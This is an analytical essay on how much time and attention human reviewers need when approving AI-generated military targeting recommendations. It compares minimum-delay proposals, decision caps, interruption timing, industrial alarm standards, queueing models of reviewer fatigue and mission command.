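Amoroso and colleagues would extend *meaningful human control*, a standard that lawyers and campaigners developed for autonomous weapons, to decision-support systems. A person would have to be able to check whether the system has perceived the situation correctly, reach a considered view of its recommendation and estimate the likely effects of acting on it, rather than just sign off. Designers would slow the system down at high-stakes decisions or have it warn users when they seem to be relying on it too heavily. Commanders would spell out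 who is responsible for what, and training would teach scepticism of the system as well as how to operate it. The group would prefer to set these requirements in a treaty, with national doctrine and military manuals as second best. A white paper on NATO's lessons-learned portal, where allied forces share experience from operations and exercises, also calls for protecting time to reflect.

None of this shows that a person must pause before every strike. The legal duties fall on everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack, so a commander who sets strict limits beforehand may already have exercised some of the judgment the law requires. The case for a pause is strongest when the deciding facts emerge late, such as whether a family has moved into a house since the morning.

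### The five-second proposal

In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in 2026, ARI policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik proposes a legal minimum delay of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the resulting engagement.

The article opens with an imagined naval intelligence officer on a destroyer in the South China Sea. Her screen shows a fast attack boat closing on an aircraft carrier group, a confidence score of 94% and a recommendation to strike that she can authorise at once. She has time to read the score, but not to ask whether the radio signal the software matched to the boat came from it, or whether the software's training data included that type of hull seen from that angle. She approves the strike, and the system logs her approval.

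Five seconds wouldn't be enough for her to ask those questions either. Viteznik argues only that human judgment should be presumed unreliable in many situations when people have less than five seconds, and that some minimal awareness becomes possible when they have more. She takes the number mainly from studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars and of soldiers telling friend from enemy.

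The minimum delay would be the default for non-urgent lethal decisions about people and about platforms such as ships, aircraft and vehicles. Viteznik would exempt weapons that destroy incoming munitions, because no rule can create more time in those cases. Trophy and Iron Fist, for example, protect armoured vehicles by stopping rockets and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds, and other systems intercept artillery and mortar shells within seconds of detecting them. Commanders in the field could waive the delay when operations required it, or demand a longer one where many civilians are present, where the type of target is ambiguous or where the effects are hard to reverse.

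The exemption depends on knowing that the target is a munition. In 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet after the system misclassified it as a missile. Under an exemption for incoming missiles, a similar mistake could remove the delay in which people might have caught it.

### How many approvals the minimum allows

A person who spends five seconds on each recommendation can approve 720 in an hour. The table below compares this with slower rates.

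| Time per recommendation | Most approvals per person per hour |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds (Viteznik's minimum) | 720 |
| 20 seconds (reported for Lavender) | 180 |
| 72 seconds (the US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, shared among 20 people) | 50 |
| 2 minutes | 30 |

The rule would not have affected the reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, four times the minimum. It wouldn't slow the Army's planned 1,000 decisions an hour either.

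Even 720 is not a firm limit, because the five seconds are counted separately for each recommendation, from its appearance to the engagement. If 100 recommendations arrive together, a reviewer could approve them all with one click, and the weapons could fire five seconds after the recommendations appeared. The reviewer could also approve after one second and look away for the other four.

Congress could instead require five seconds of one person's undivided attention for each target. A single reviewer would then need 500 seconds, or more than eight minutes, to review the same 100 targets, which could be a serious handicap against a mass drone attack. Letting the review windows overlap would avoid most of that delay but give little protection. The article doesn't specify whether they can overlap, so anyone drafting the law would have to decide.

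### Caps, checks and second reviewers

A cap on the number of decisions per person per hour protects total review time and lets the reviewer choose how to divide it among cases. With a cap of 30, a reviewer could spend 30 seconds on each of 20 tanks in open desert and five minutes on each of ten houses, which adds up to an hour. The reviewer could also rush through all 30 in the first ten minutes, so a cap works better alongside a minimum time per decision.

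The effect of a cap depends on whether it counts rejections as well as approvals. If only approvals count, a reviewer facing 60 proposals in an hour under a cap of 30 can skim them all and approve 30. The cap then limits the number of strikes but does very little to ensure that each one is reviewed carefully. If rejections count too, the reviewer has no reason to skim, but 30 proposals remain unread at the end of the hour and someone has to decide what happens to them.

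Capping the machine's output avoids a backlog. Three reviewers who need two minutes per item could judge 90 items an hour without a pause. If the commander wants them busy no more than 70% of the time, the cap should be 63 an hour, or 21 for each reviewer. If a reviewer goes off shift, the cap should fall at once. The drawback is that a cap also filters what reviewers see, since a system that has found 200 possible targets and may show only 63 must leave out 137.

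Required checks are meant to ensure that people use the time. The software could keep the approval button inactive until the reviewer has named a second source that confirms the target. It could also ask for the reviewer's own estimate of how many civilians are nearby before showing the machine's. The ICRC recommends designs that allow people to cross-check an output against another source. However, a check only helps with errors it can reveal. The reported check on Lavender's targets established that a person was male, which could expose the occasional misidentified woman but could not show whether a man was a militant. Researchers have tested whether compulsory checks improve decisions made with AI advice.

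A second reviewer can catch what the first one misses. Suppose the first misses 20% of faulty recommendations. If the second is equally good and makes mistakes independently, only 4% get past both. But if both rely on the same misleading screen, and the second misses half of the faults the first missed, 10% get through, even though the review takes twice the staff time. The second reviewer would catch more if the force supplied different evidence and withheld the first reviewer's verdict.

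Longer windows make most sense where harm is irreversible, as with a strike on a house. An operator who turns on a radar jammer by mistake can switch it off a minute later. A command might therefore allow jamming at once, but require a two-minute wait before an attack on an empty vehicle and a ten-minute wait before an attack on a building. Review can sometimes continue after launch, though not for an artillery shell. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and its crew can still divert it, reviewers can keep checking for most of the flight, with little delay to the attack.

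### Would waiting hand the initiative to an enemy?

Viteznik accepts that a five-second minimum would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that engage at machine speed. She replies in part that US forces already face delays, because data links are slow and often fail in combat. That isn't very persuasive, since a compulsory wait would add to the delays that forces can't avoid. She also notes that the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems still leave their supervisors a few seconds to intervene.

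A better reply is that five seconds adds little to the length of most military tasks. In the Air Force experiment of May 2026, air battle managers using AI tools took roughly ten minutes over each tasking, so another five seconds would have added less than 1%. But five seconds could decide the outcome in missile defence, which Viteznik exempts, and in close fighting between drones or armoured vehicles, where a commander would have to use the waiver.

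Delays long enough for real scrutiny are harder to defend in this way, and whether they are worth it depends on how many errors the extra time would catch and how many valid targets would escape meanwhile. If a system made 100 recommendations with the 10% error rate reported for Lavender, and an extra minute of review caught half the errors, waiting would prevent five wrongful strikes. If one in 50 of the 90 valid targets escaped during that minute, the force would lose about two of them, and few commanders could justify refusing to wait. If the targets were missile launchers about to fire and half of them got away, the force would lose 45, and missiles from some of them might kill people the same day.

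This argument depends heavily on the assumption that an extra minute of review catches half the errors. If reviewers use the extra time badly, waiting loses targets and saves nobody. The harm from losing a target is also uncertain, because it depends on how much speed contributes to winning.

Armies sometimes see value in waiting. The ICRC cites a 2016 US Army guide to preventing civilian casualties in support of "tactical patience", which means slowing an operation down to find out more before using force. For example, a patrol might choose to watch a suspicious vehicle for another minute. Supporters of built-in delay would make this kind of waiting a requirement.

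### Could a low minimum excuse empty approval?

Critics can also object that the proposal is too weak and might make matters worse. At present, an officer who approves a strike after five seconds may have to explain why that was enough time. If five seconds became the legal minimum, the same officer could produce a log showing compliance with the law, and an empty approval would look like a proper review.

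Viteznik answers that the armed services would remain free to require more than the minimum. But she wants a law because she doesn't expect them to protect time for judgment on their own. If she is right, commanders under pressure will seldom lengthen the window, and they may use the waiver freely. In her own example, an attack boat is closing on an aircraft carrier, and almost any commander would call that decision urgent.

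The minimum would still rule out the worst case, in which a strike follows the recommendation so quickly that the person couldn't have read it. That would help, provided nobody treats five seconds as evidence of meaningful review. Congress could also make the waiver harder to abuse by requiring a senior officer to sign it, record the reason and renew it after a few hours. It could set the longer windows for houses and crowded areas rather than leave them to commanders.

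Records of rejections would be more informative than records of time. If 3% of a tool's proposals are bad, a reviewer who approves 200 in a row has a 99.8% chance of having passed at least one bad proposal, assuming errors are independent. An inspector couldn't tell from such a run which approval was wrong, but would have good reason to look. The method needs a reasonable estimate of the error rate, which is much harder to get in a war than in an exercise. Commanders would also have to avoid turning that rate into a quota, because a reviewer who must reject 3% can do so without reading anything.

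### What law and policy require

The rule in the law of war closest to a time requirement is the duty to take precautions in attack. People who plan or decide on an attack must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so the rule sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on targets per hour.

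The duty to do everything feasible can nevertheless be demanding. A crew with eight seconds before a missile hits may lawfully decide in eight seconds. A targeting cell that could have taken ten minutes, but took 20 seconds because its superiors wanted more targets, would have much more trouble showing that it complied. Amoroso and colleagues go further and conclude that the reported practice in Gaza breached the duty. Their legal reasoning is plausible if the reports are accurate. But their conclusion relies on anonymous accounts of a general practice, and the facts of each strike would matter in any court.

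US policy also leaves the review time open. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive reissued in January 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgment for every situation. The Department of Defense also requires the people who use these weapons to take appropriate care, and requires proof that the weapons perform reliably under realistic conditions. A designer could meet all of these requirements without providing any particular review time.

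The directive applies only to weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets, such as Maven, probably falls outside it unless it forms part of a weapon. This is a large gap for anyone who wants to slow recommendations, because such software produces most of them.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Pentagon head Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version had become public by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

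Some senators want to turn the directive's main phrase into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft of the 2027 defence bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026. The draft would require people to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment and would keep ultimate responsibility for the use of force with commanders and operators. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without such judgment. That could cover decision-support systems, which the directive probably omits. But the bill doesn't define the judgment it would require, and it sets no minimum time or maximum rate.

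International negotiators are further from a rule. Their talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. Before the treaty's review conference in Geneva that November, Brazil and six other countries proposed starting them.

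The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) names Russia as the country that blocked formal negotiations. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the agreement a significant achievement.

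Even a successful treaty might not slow a system like Maven, because the talks concern autonomous weapons, not decision-support systems. The ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons calls for limits on the duration, scope and scale of their use, but those limits would not guarantee a person time to think.

Military units may be the first to set actual numbers. An article on AI targeting in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, ends with five draft procedures for units to adapt while they wait for formal doctrine. A unit can write a two-minute minimum or a cap of 20 decisions an hour into its standing orders without waiting for Congress or negotiators in Geneva, and can change the figure if an exercise shows it is wrong. But the commander who writes such an order can also cancel it under pressure, which is why Viteznik wants a minimum in law.

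## The view that systems should filter and pace what people see

A cap of 63 targets an hour limits how many a system shows, but does not determine which ones it shows or when. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, treat those choices as the main design problem. They see attention as the scarce resource in a control room or headquarters, and think software should ration it. The machine can run at full speed as long as it holds back most of what it finds and shows the rest when a person can deal with it.

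Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, make the military case for filtering. They start from the inverted U described earlier, for which they cite Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis. Past its peak, a commander is better off seeing less. Matei and Reed illustrate this with a Ukrainian captain near Bakhmut, whose software has tagged thousands of targets in drone video that day. His screen shows only enemy markers with threat levels and confidence scores. When the one alert that matters to him reports a suspected armoured column three kilometres away, he requests a strike without opening the full video, while analysts at headquarters continue to study the whole picture.

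Armies already limit information this way. A planning staff reads a great deal but sends out an order containing only the tasks each unit needs to know about. Matei and Reed want AI to take over more of the sifting, which staffs now do largely by hand.

People also choose what to pay attention to, but not always well. According to *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026), commanders who concentrate on the most valuable information may develop tunnel vision and miss a signal at the edge of the screen. If they have to watch several displays, some may be out of sight. A system that directs their attention could help, provided it has a good rule for deciding what matters.

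### Letting the commander name what matters

US forces can filter information without software by having commanders identify the information that is critical to making a decision in time. These commander's critical information requirements include priority intelligence requirements, which concern the enemy and the surroundings, and friendly force information requirements, which concern the commander's own troops.

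Bolton and Prescott (2024), in *Commander's Critical Information Requirements*, recommend working backwards from the decision. The staff lists the decisions the commander will probably face, then works out what the commander would need to know for each. The result takes an "if, and, then" form, as in this invented example:

- *If* the enemy's reserve brigade crosses the river,
- *and* the friendly bridging company is ready and the artillery has two days' ammunition,
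- *then* the commander decides whether to send in the reserve.

The first line is an intelligence requirement and the second a friendly force requirement. The commander still judges whether and when to act.

An AI system could treat such a list as a set of standing searches. News that the brigade has crossed the river would go to the commander at once, and news of a broken-down supply truck would stay in the database. The list has to be short to be useful. Gen. Frederick Franks, who led a US corps in the 1991 Gulf War, tried to limit his intelligence questions to six, according to the magazine Armchair General.

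Commanders also want to hear about some events that call for no decision, such as a soldier's death or an incident likely to reach the press. Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a guide from the Pentagon's joint training staff, puts these events on a separate list of "wake-up criteria". In one example, one of five senior people is told about a minor firefight, four about a major one, and all five about a breach of the rules of engagement.

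Bolton and Prescott found from exercises that staffs often confuse the two lists, so events that need no decision end up among the critical requirements. The lists also go out of date. The U.S. Army's *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making* describes a division that assessed its operation every day in an exercise but did not deliberately revisit the assumptions behind its plan. When its leaders ordered a review of the friendly force requirements, the staff struggled to work out how to write new ones.

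Even a well-kept list covers only decisions that someone foresaw. Joint Staff J7 observed that such lists work better for a tactical unit than for the headquarters of a large force. Senior commanders' major decisions often come from broad assessments and conversations with partners, rather than from watch-floor reports. A filter built only from the list would also hold back early signs of anything nobody had anticipated.

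### Ranking, grouping and batching

When the list doesn't settle what to show, software can score each item and show either everything above a set score (a threshold) or the best few whatever their scores (a ranking). Suppose a system scores possible targets from 0 to 100 and shows everything above 80. That might mean five targets an hour on a quiet night and 500 during a major attack. A ranking that always shows the top 20 keeps the number steady, but on the quiet night it fills 15 places with weak candidates. Using both rules together removes those weak candidates, but during the attack it still leaves 480 good ones unseen.

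The score also has to reflect more than the software's confidence. A parked truck that the software recognises with 99% confidence may matter less than a possible missile launcher at 60%.

Grouping reduces the number of items a reviewer sees without discarding any. If 40 detections come from one convoy, the reviewer can see one convoy. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management* lists several versions from industrial control rooms. In one, a "high" pressure alarm can disappear once the "high-high" alarm sounds, because the second includes the first. A good grouping also separates what the user can act on from what they can't, unlike the submarine alert list described earlier. Grouping is risky when the items need approval, because one click on a convoy could approve 40 strikes. The reviewer needs to be able to open the group and reject a single vehicle.

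Batching holds items and delivers several together, so people spend less time getting back to their main task. If an officer needs 30 seconds to return to a plan after each interruption, 20 items delivered one at a time take up ten minutes of recovery, while four batches of five take up two. But the officer sees the items later. If batches are delivered every 15 minutes, an item that arrives at a random moment waits seven and a half minutes on average.

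All these methods assume that the system *pushes* information, showing it to people who have not asked for it. With *pull*, the information stays in the system until someone looks for it. Pull lets people choose when to look, but they have to know there is something to look for. Newer systems tend towards push. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a planning system that detects when a unit has finished its task or suffered losses and proposes new assignments without waiting for a request. A sensible system would push information that answers the commander's critical requirements and leave most other information to pull.

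### Four ways to time an interruption

A system may push information to people at a bad moment. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes how an air traffic controller in Detroit interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew's preflight checklist with new taxi instructions and a wind warning. The crew never went back to the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position, and crashed.

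McFarlane, a computer scientist at Lockheed Martin, compared four ways of timing an interruption. An operator might, for example, be guiding a drone while eight software agents watch for events that might affect its mission.

- *Immediate*: an agent that finds something takes over the screen at once.
- *Negotiated*: the agent signals that it has something, and the operator decides when to look.
- *Mediated*: another program decides when the operator can be interrupted.
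- *Scheduled*: the agents report at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

McFarlane tested these on 36 volunteers, most of them recruited at a university, with a simplified version of a job on US Navy Aegis warships. The main task was a video game in which stretcher-bearers caught diplomats jumping from an embassy. Each diplomat had to bounce three times in three places to survive, and 59 of them jumped in four and a half minutes. Meanwhile, 80 small puzzles appeared in which the player had to match a shape or a colour. Each puzzle covered the game, which continued behind it.

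In the negotiated version, a blank puzzle appeared for 150 milliseconds, and the player pressed a key when ready. The mediated version counted the diplomats on the screen and held puzzles back while there were many, up to a limit of about six. The scheduled version delivered puzzles every 25 seconds.

| Aim | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Saving diplomats | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Solving puzzles correctly | Any except immediate | Immediate |
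| Solving puzzles promptly | Immediate | Scheduled or negotiated |
| Leaving no puzzle undone | Immediate or mediated | Scheduled or negotiated |
| Players' preference | Negotiated or mediated | Immediate or scheduled |

One participant, for example, saved 80 of 118 diplomats with no interruptions, 65 with negotiated ones, 46 with either immediate or mediated ones, and 39 with scheduled ones. McFarlane concluded that negotiation is the best general choice, but that immediate interruption is better when small differences in promptness are critical. In a headquarters, that would mean interrupting an officer at once for a missile warning but letting the officer choose when to see a routine recommendation.

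Besides its timing, the negotiated version had the advantage that players could leave a queue of puzzles half finished and return to the game. In the other versions they had to clear the whole queue first. In the scheduled version that meant solving about seven puzzles in a row with the game hidden, so its poor result may be weak evidence about batching on a display where both tasks stay visible.

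The mediated version did not save measurably more diplomats than immediate interruption, perhaps because the number of diplomats is a crude measure of how busy someone is. A more elaborate scheme did better in a later test. Initial results in *A framework for context-sensitive coordination of human interruptions in human-computer interaction* showed that its computer-mediated timing helped people get back to their main task sooner.

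Players differed a lot in how they coped. Some seemed to track the hidden game in their heads and solve puzzles in the gaps, while others nearly finished one task before turning to the other. Players' ratings of their own skill with interruptions did not predict their scores, but they tended to do best on several measures with whichever of the four methods they liked most. This supports letting officers choose their own setting for routine items.

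McFarlane called the resulting design guidelines tentative, partly because the two tasks were unrelated. When a staff officer is interrupted, the interruption often concerns the plan the officer is already working on, and postponing it might mean finishing a plan that the new information has made useless.

### Alarm limits in industrial plants

Engineers at refineries and chemical plants have gone further and set numerical limits on alarms. Their main references are the US standard ISA-18.2 and the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association's guide EEMUA 191, now in its fourth edition (*Alarm Systems*, 2024). Here, an alarm is a signal that requires the operator to act.

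| Situation | Alarms per operator |
|---|---|
| Target for normal running | Fewer than 1 in 10 minutes |
| Most that is manageable in the long run | 12 an hour, or 2 in 10 minutes |
| Target just after a major upset | Fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes |
| Alarm flood | Begins above 10 in 10 minutes, ends below 5 |

The targets for normal running and for upsets come from EEMUA, as summarised by the engineering company ABB. The hourly maximum comes from the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, and the definition of a flood from a paper published by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE).

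Plants can meet these limits, but many haven't. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reports a survey of 37 operator consoles, of which about a third met the target for normal running. About another quarter had one or two alarms in ten minutes, so roughly four in ten were above the manageable level.

Sixty proposed targets an hour, the figure in the earlier staffing example, is ten every ten minutes, which is at the edge of an alarm flood. According to an article in Chemical Engineering, operators can respond at that rate only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple, but judging whether a house is a lawful target isn't simple. However, a target reviewer may have no other job, while a plant operator has a process to run between alarms. The limits also come largely from the practical experience of the companies that helped write them, so they are better used as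 a warning sign than as a quota for a targeting cell. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* adds that the number of alarms is only one of the things that matter.

Two features of the alarm standards would transfer easily to command systems. The first is the use of separate limits for the start and end of a flood. A command system could start grouping items when more than ten arrive in ten minutes and continue until the rate falls below five. If it stopped at ten, it might switch back and forth every minute. The second is a limit on the share of items marked urgent. ABB quotes EEMUA's recommended shares as 5% high priority and 15% medium, which leaves about 80% low. At 12 alarms an hour, a 12-hour shift would bring 144 alarms, about seven of them high priority. If software marked half its recommendations urgent,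 reviewers would learn almost nothing from the label.

### How air traffic managers limit demand

Air traffic managers hold work back before it reaches controllers. They divide the sky into sectors, each assigned to a controller or a small team, and estimate how many aircraft each sector can handle. They lower the estimate when thunderstorms close part of the sector or the team is short-staffed. Because airlines file their routes in advance, managers can forecast how many aircraft will enter each sector and when.

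If the forecast exceeds the capacity, they can delay some departures, send flights around the sector or increase the spacing between aircraft. Delaying departures moves the queue from the air to the ground. An aircraft at the gate burns little fuel and needs no attention from the busy controller, and its passengers arrive late but safely. Because another part of the system acted hours earlier, the controller doesn't have to ask for relief in the middle of a crisis.

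A headquarters could copy this for work it can predict. If a staff knows that a satellite pass at 14:00 will produce 200 possible targets, it can bring in reviewers or postpone a planning meeting. But an enemy doesn't announce its movements in advance, as airlines do with flight plans. Delay is also safer in aviation because an aircraft held at the gate will still be there later, while many targets, such as missile launchers, may have moved.

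### Why equal time for every item can be a bad policy

When there is too little time for everything, a conscientious reviewer might divide it equally. Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, proved that this can be close to the worst choice. They considered an operator with *N* identical yes-or-no tasks and a total time *T*. A function *f(t)* gives the probability of a correct decision after *t* seconds, and it is S-shaped, like the speed-accuracy curve described earlier. To get the most correct decisions, the operator should pick a number of tasks *m*, give each of them *T/m* seconds, and leave the rest. The best number, *m\**, is the value of *m* that makes

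*m × f(T/m)*

as large as possible.

Suppose a reviewer has 120 items and one hour, or 3,600 seconds, and that

*f(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(0.1t − 6)))*

Here *f* is the chance that the reviewer has worked out the right answer. It is tiny at first, reaches 50% after 60 seconds and then climbs towards 100%.

| Items reviewed | Seconds each | Chance of a correct judgement | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
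| 120 | 30 | 4.7% | 5.7 |
| 90 | 40 | 11.9% | 10.7 |
| 60 | 60 | 50% | 30.0 |
| 45 | 80 | 88.1% | 39.6 |
| 36 | 100 | 98.2% | 35.4 |
| 30 | 120 | 99.8% | 29.9 |

A reviewer who divides an hour equally among all 120 items makes about six correct judgements. Reviewing only 45 items, for 80 seconds each, yields about 40, the maximum for this curve. Reviewing fewer wastes time on items the reviewer has almost certainly settled.

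The shape of the curve explains the result. Two items at 30 seconds each give a combined 0.09 correct judgements. If the reviewer drops one and spends all 60 seconds on the other, the total rises to 0.5. On the early part of the curve, where it steepens, concentrating time on fewer items raises the total. On the later part, where it flattens, dividing time more evenly does. For example, moving ten seconds from an item at 90 seconds to one at 70 gains more than it loses. So the items that receive any time should all receive the same amount. If the curve flattened from the first second, it would be best to give every item equal time, as Srivastava and colleagues also showed.

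The example puts the equal-time policy at a disadvantage because it gives no credit to a reviewer who has not worked out the answer, even though a yes-or-no question can be guessed correctly. If the reviewer tosses a coin for every unsettled item, including all the unread ones, equal time produces about 63 correct answers out of 120 and the selective policy about 80. The gap narrows, but 45 is still the best number of items to review.

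Coin tosses are useful only for this comparison. An unread proposal must never count as approved. In a system that acts unless someone objects, 75 unread proposals would all go ahead, and if one in ten were wrong, seven or eight bad strikes would follow. The selective policy is acceptable only if unread proposals stay blocked, and someone has to accept that valid targets among them may escape.

Srivastava and colleagues also gave one point for a correct decision and deducted nothing for a wrong one. A reviewer who spends 80 seconds on each of 45 items gets about five wrong. If each wrong decision cancels one correct one, it is best to review about 40 items for 90 seconds each. If it cancels ten, the best number falls to 33, at 109 seconds each. A commander who regards a strike on the wrong house as much worse than a missed target should therefore want fewer, longer reviews than the basic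 formula gives.

The tasks in the model are identical, so it does not matter which ones the operator leaves. Real items differ, so choosing which 45 to review raises the ranking problem again. The curves would also differ between items, since a house takes longer to judge than a tank in open desert.

### When items lose value while they wait

Srivastava and colleagues then added a penalty for delay. In one example, ten tasks are waiting, and each loses 0.02 points for every second it waits or is under review. The operator's curve rises faster than before, reaching 50% after five seconds. Under their formula, the operator should skip the first four tasks, spend 6.8 seconds on the fifth and gradually increase the time to 8.9 seconds on the last. Time spent on an early task delays every task behind it, so longer reviews are worthwhile only once the queue is short. As the pressure grows, the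 time per task falls only to a minimum useful amount, and the operator should skip any task that would get less.

In the third version, new tasks keep arriving at random. The operator, or a program advising the operator, plans the next ten tasks and plans again after the operator does the first. The total benefit was highest when tasks arrived slowly enough that only one was in the queue at a time. For an AI command system, that would mean sending the next recommendation when the reviewer is ready for it. The reviewer would then feel no pressure from 50 others waiting, though the enemy might still create some.

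### Giving the operator a rest

So far the operator has been equally capable at the start and the end of a shift. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, let recent work affect speed. They describe the operator's state with a number *x* between 0 and 1, which changes according to

*dx/dt = (b − x) ÷ τ*

The value of *b* is 1 while the operator is working and 0 while the operator is idle. So *x* is a running average of how busy the operator has recently been, and it rises towards 1 during work and falls towards 0 during rest. The constant *τ* (tau) sets how quickly past activity loses weight in that average. If *τ* is 30 minutes, *x* reaches 0.63 when a rested operator works for 30 minutes without a break.

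The time the operator needs for a task depends on *x* when the task begins. Savla and Frazzoli allow for a U-shaped relation, in which both an idle operator and an overworked one are slow. They propose releasing the next task only when *x* is at or below a certain threshold, and prove that no other way of timing the releases can sustain a higher arrival rate without the queue growing forever.

A simplified example shows why a pause can increase output. Suppose a reviewer takes two minutes per item while *x* is 0.7 or below, and steadily longer above that, up to four minutes as *x* approaches 1. A reviewer who works through a backlog without stopping ends up near 1 and completes 15 items an hour. If the system instead releases items only when *x* is 0.7 or below, each two-minute review raises *x* from 0.70 to 0.72, and with *τ* at 30 minutes, *x* returns to 0.70 after 49 seconds of rest. At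 two minutes and 49 seconds per item, the reviewer completes about 21 an hour.

If 20 items arrive every hour, the reviewer can keep up under either policy as long as there is no backlog. Suppose a burst of 30 items then creates one. Without pauses, the reviewer works continuously and slows down until the backlog is growing by five items an hour, long after the burst has ended. With pauses, the backlog shrinks by about one item an hour.

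In *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators* (2011), Savla and Frazzoli extended the model to items that need different amounts of work. To their surprise, the highest sustainable rate was greater than when every item needed the average amount. They also mention that engineers use similar models for motorways and national airspace. A traffic light on a slip road, for instance, holds cars back so that the motorway keeps moving.

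### Delaying or dropping

Savla and Frazzoli's rule delays tasks but eventually completes them all, while Srivastava and colleagues' policy drops some permanently. Delay suits items that keep their value, such as a bridge or a proposal for next week's supply routes, while dropping suits items that expire, such as a vehicle that has driven off. A system that only delayed items might have reviewers spend hours on targets that had already left.

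Delaying items also works only if they arrive no faster than the reviewer can sustainably handle. If 30 items an hour reached the reviewer who can complete 21, the queue would grow by nine an hour however the system timed them. Savla and Frazzoli proved this limit as well. The command would then have to add reviewers, drop items or shorten each review, and the S-shaped curve shows how badly shorter reviews can turn out.

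A practical system would combine filtering and pacing. It could discard expired items, give the reviewer short breaks, and record everything it dropped so that another person could check whether the filtering rule was sound. Neither model shows how to combine them, because Savla and Frazzoli's accounts for the operator slowing down but not for mistakes, and Srivastava and colleagues' accounts for mistakes but not for fatigue.

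There is little evidence from human subjects for either policy, and none from commanders. Srivastava and colleagues used numerical examples in which the system is already given the operator's accuracy curve and the arrival rate. They left open how to estimate the curve. Savla and Frazzoli took the idea of a U-shaped relation partly from the Yerkes-Dodson law, which has weak foundations. They called an earlier experiment of theirs a "loose" justification. In *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators*, Frazzoli and Savla (2012) offered what they called preliminary evidence from human operators.

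An armed force could measure the curve in an exercise by showing reviewers targets that the organisers have already identified, allowing 20 seconds for some and two minutes for others, and plotting the results separately for vehicles and houses. Finding out whether commanders would tolerate the policy is harder. The policy would require them to leave 75 of 120 items unread, or to let a reviewer rest for 49 seconds while targets wait. Many commanders would probably switch the pacing off the first time a missile launcher turned up among the items held back.

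## The view that commanders should set limits in advance

Compulsory waits, caps and paced queues all leave a person judging machine recommendations one at a time. Some military writers think that is the wrong job for a commander. A brigade commander tells a company what to achieve, where it may operate and when it may use force, but doesn't approve every shot it fires. These writers would give machines the same kind of order and have the commander concentrate on getting the order right.

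### Mission command

Western armies call this approach mission command. The commander explains the purpose of an operation and the result it should produce (the commander's intent), and sets limits and an acceptable level of risk. Subordinates choose the method. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, trace the idea to the Prussian army and note that NATO has adopted it as its overall philosophy of command. Mission command lets a captain who notices a gap in the enemy's line use it before it closes, instead of waiting for permission.

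Subordinates need to know the purpose as well as the limits. If a captain is ordered to hold a bridge until noon so that a field hospital can get away, and the hospital leaves at ten, the captain can work out that the bridge no longer matters. A captain who was told only to hold the bridge until noon may lose soldiers defending it for two more hours. A machine given a boundary and a list of permitted targets, but not the commander's reasons for choosing them, is in much the same position.

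### Approving an action and having time to stop it

The Patriot air-defence system can operate under case-by-case approval or supervisory control, as Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps with the engagement, but the battery does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it. A system could also run on limits alone, with nobody watching each case.

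| Arrangement | What the person judges | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Each action | The system holds fire |
| Veto | Each action, before a deadline | The system fires |
| Limits alone | The rule, before any action | The system fires at whatever fits the rule |

An operator who can veto engagements can judge no more cases than one who must approve each of them. If ten radar tracks appear within a minute and each takes 20 seconds to understand, the operator can judge only three. In semi-automatic mode, where the system needs approval to fire, the other seven go unengaged, and some may be missiles that get through. In automatic mode, where the system fires unless vetoed, it fires at all seven, and some may be friendly aircraft. A command that depends on vetoes in busy periods therefore leaves most of its decisions to the limits it set beforehand.

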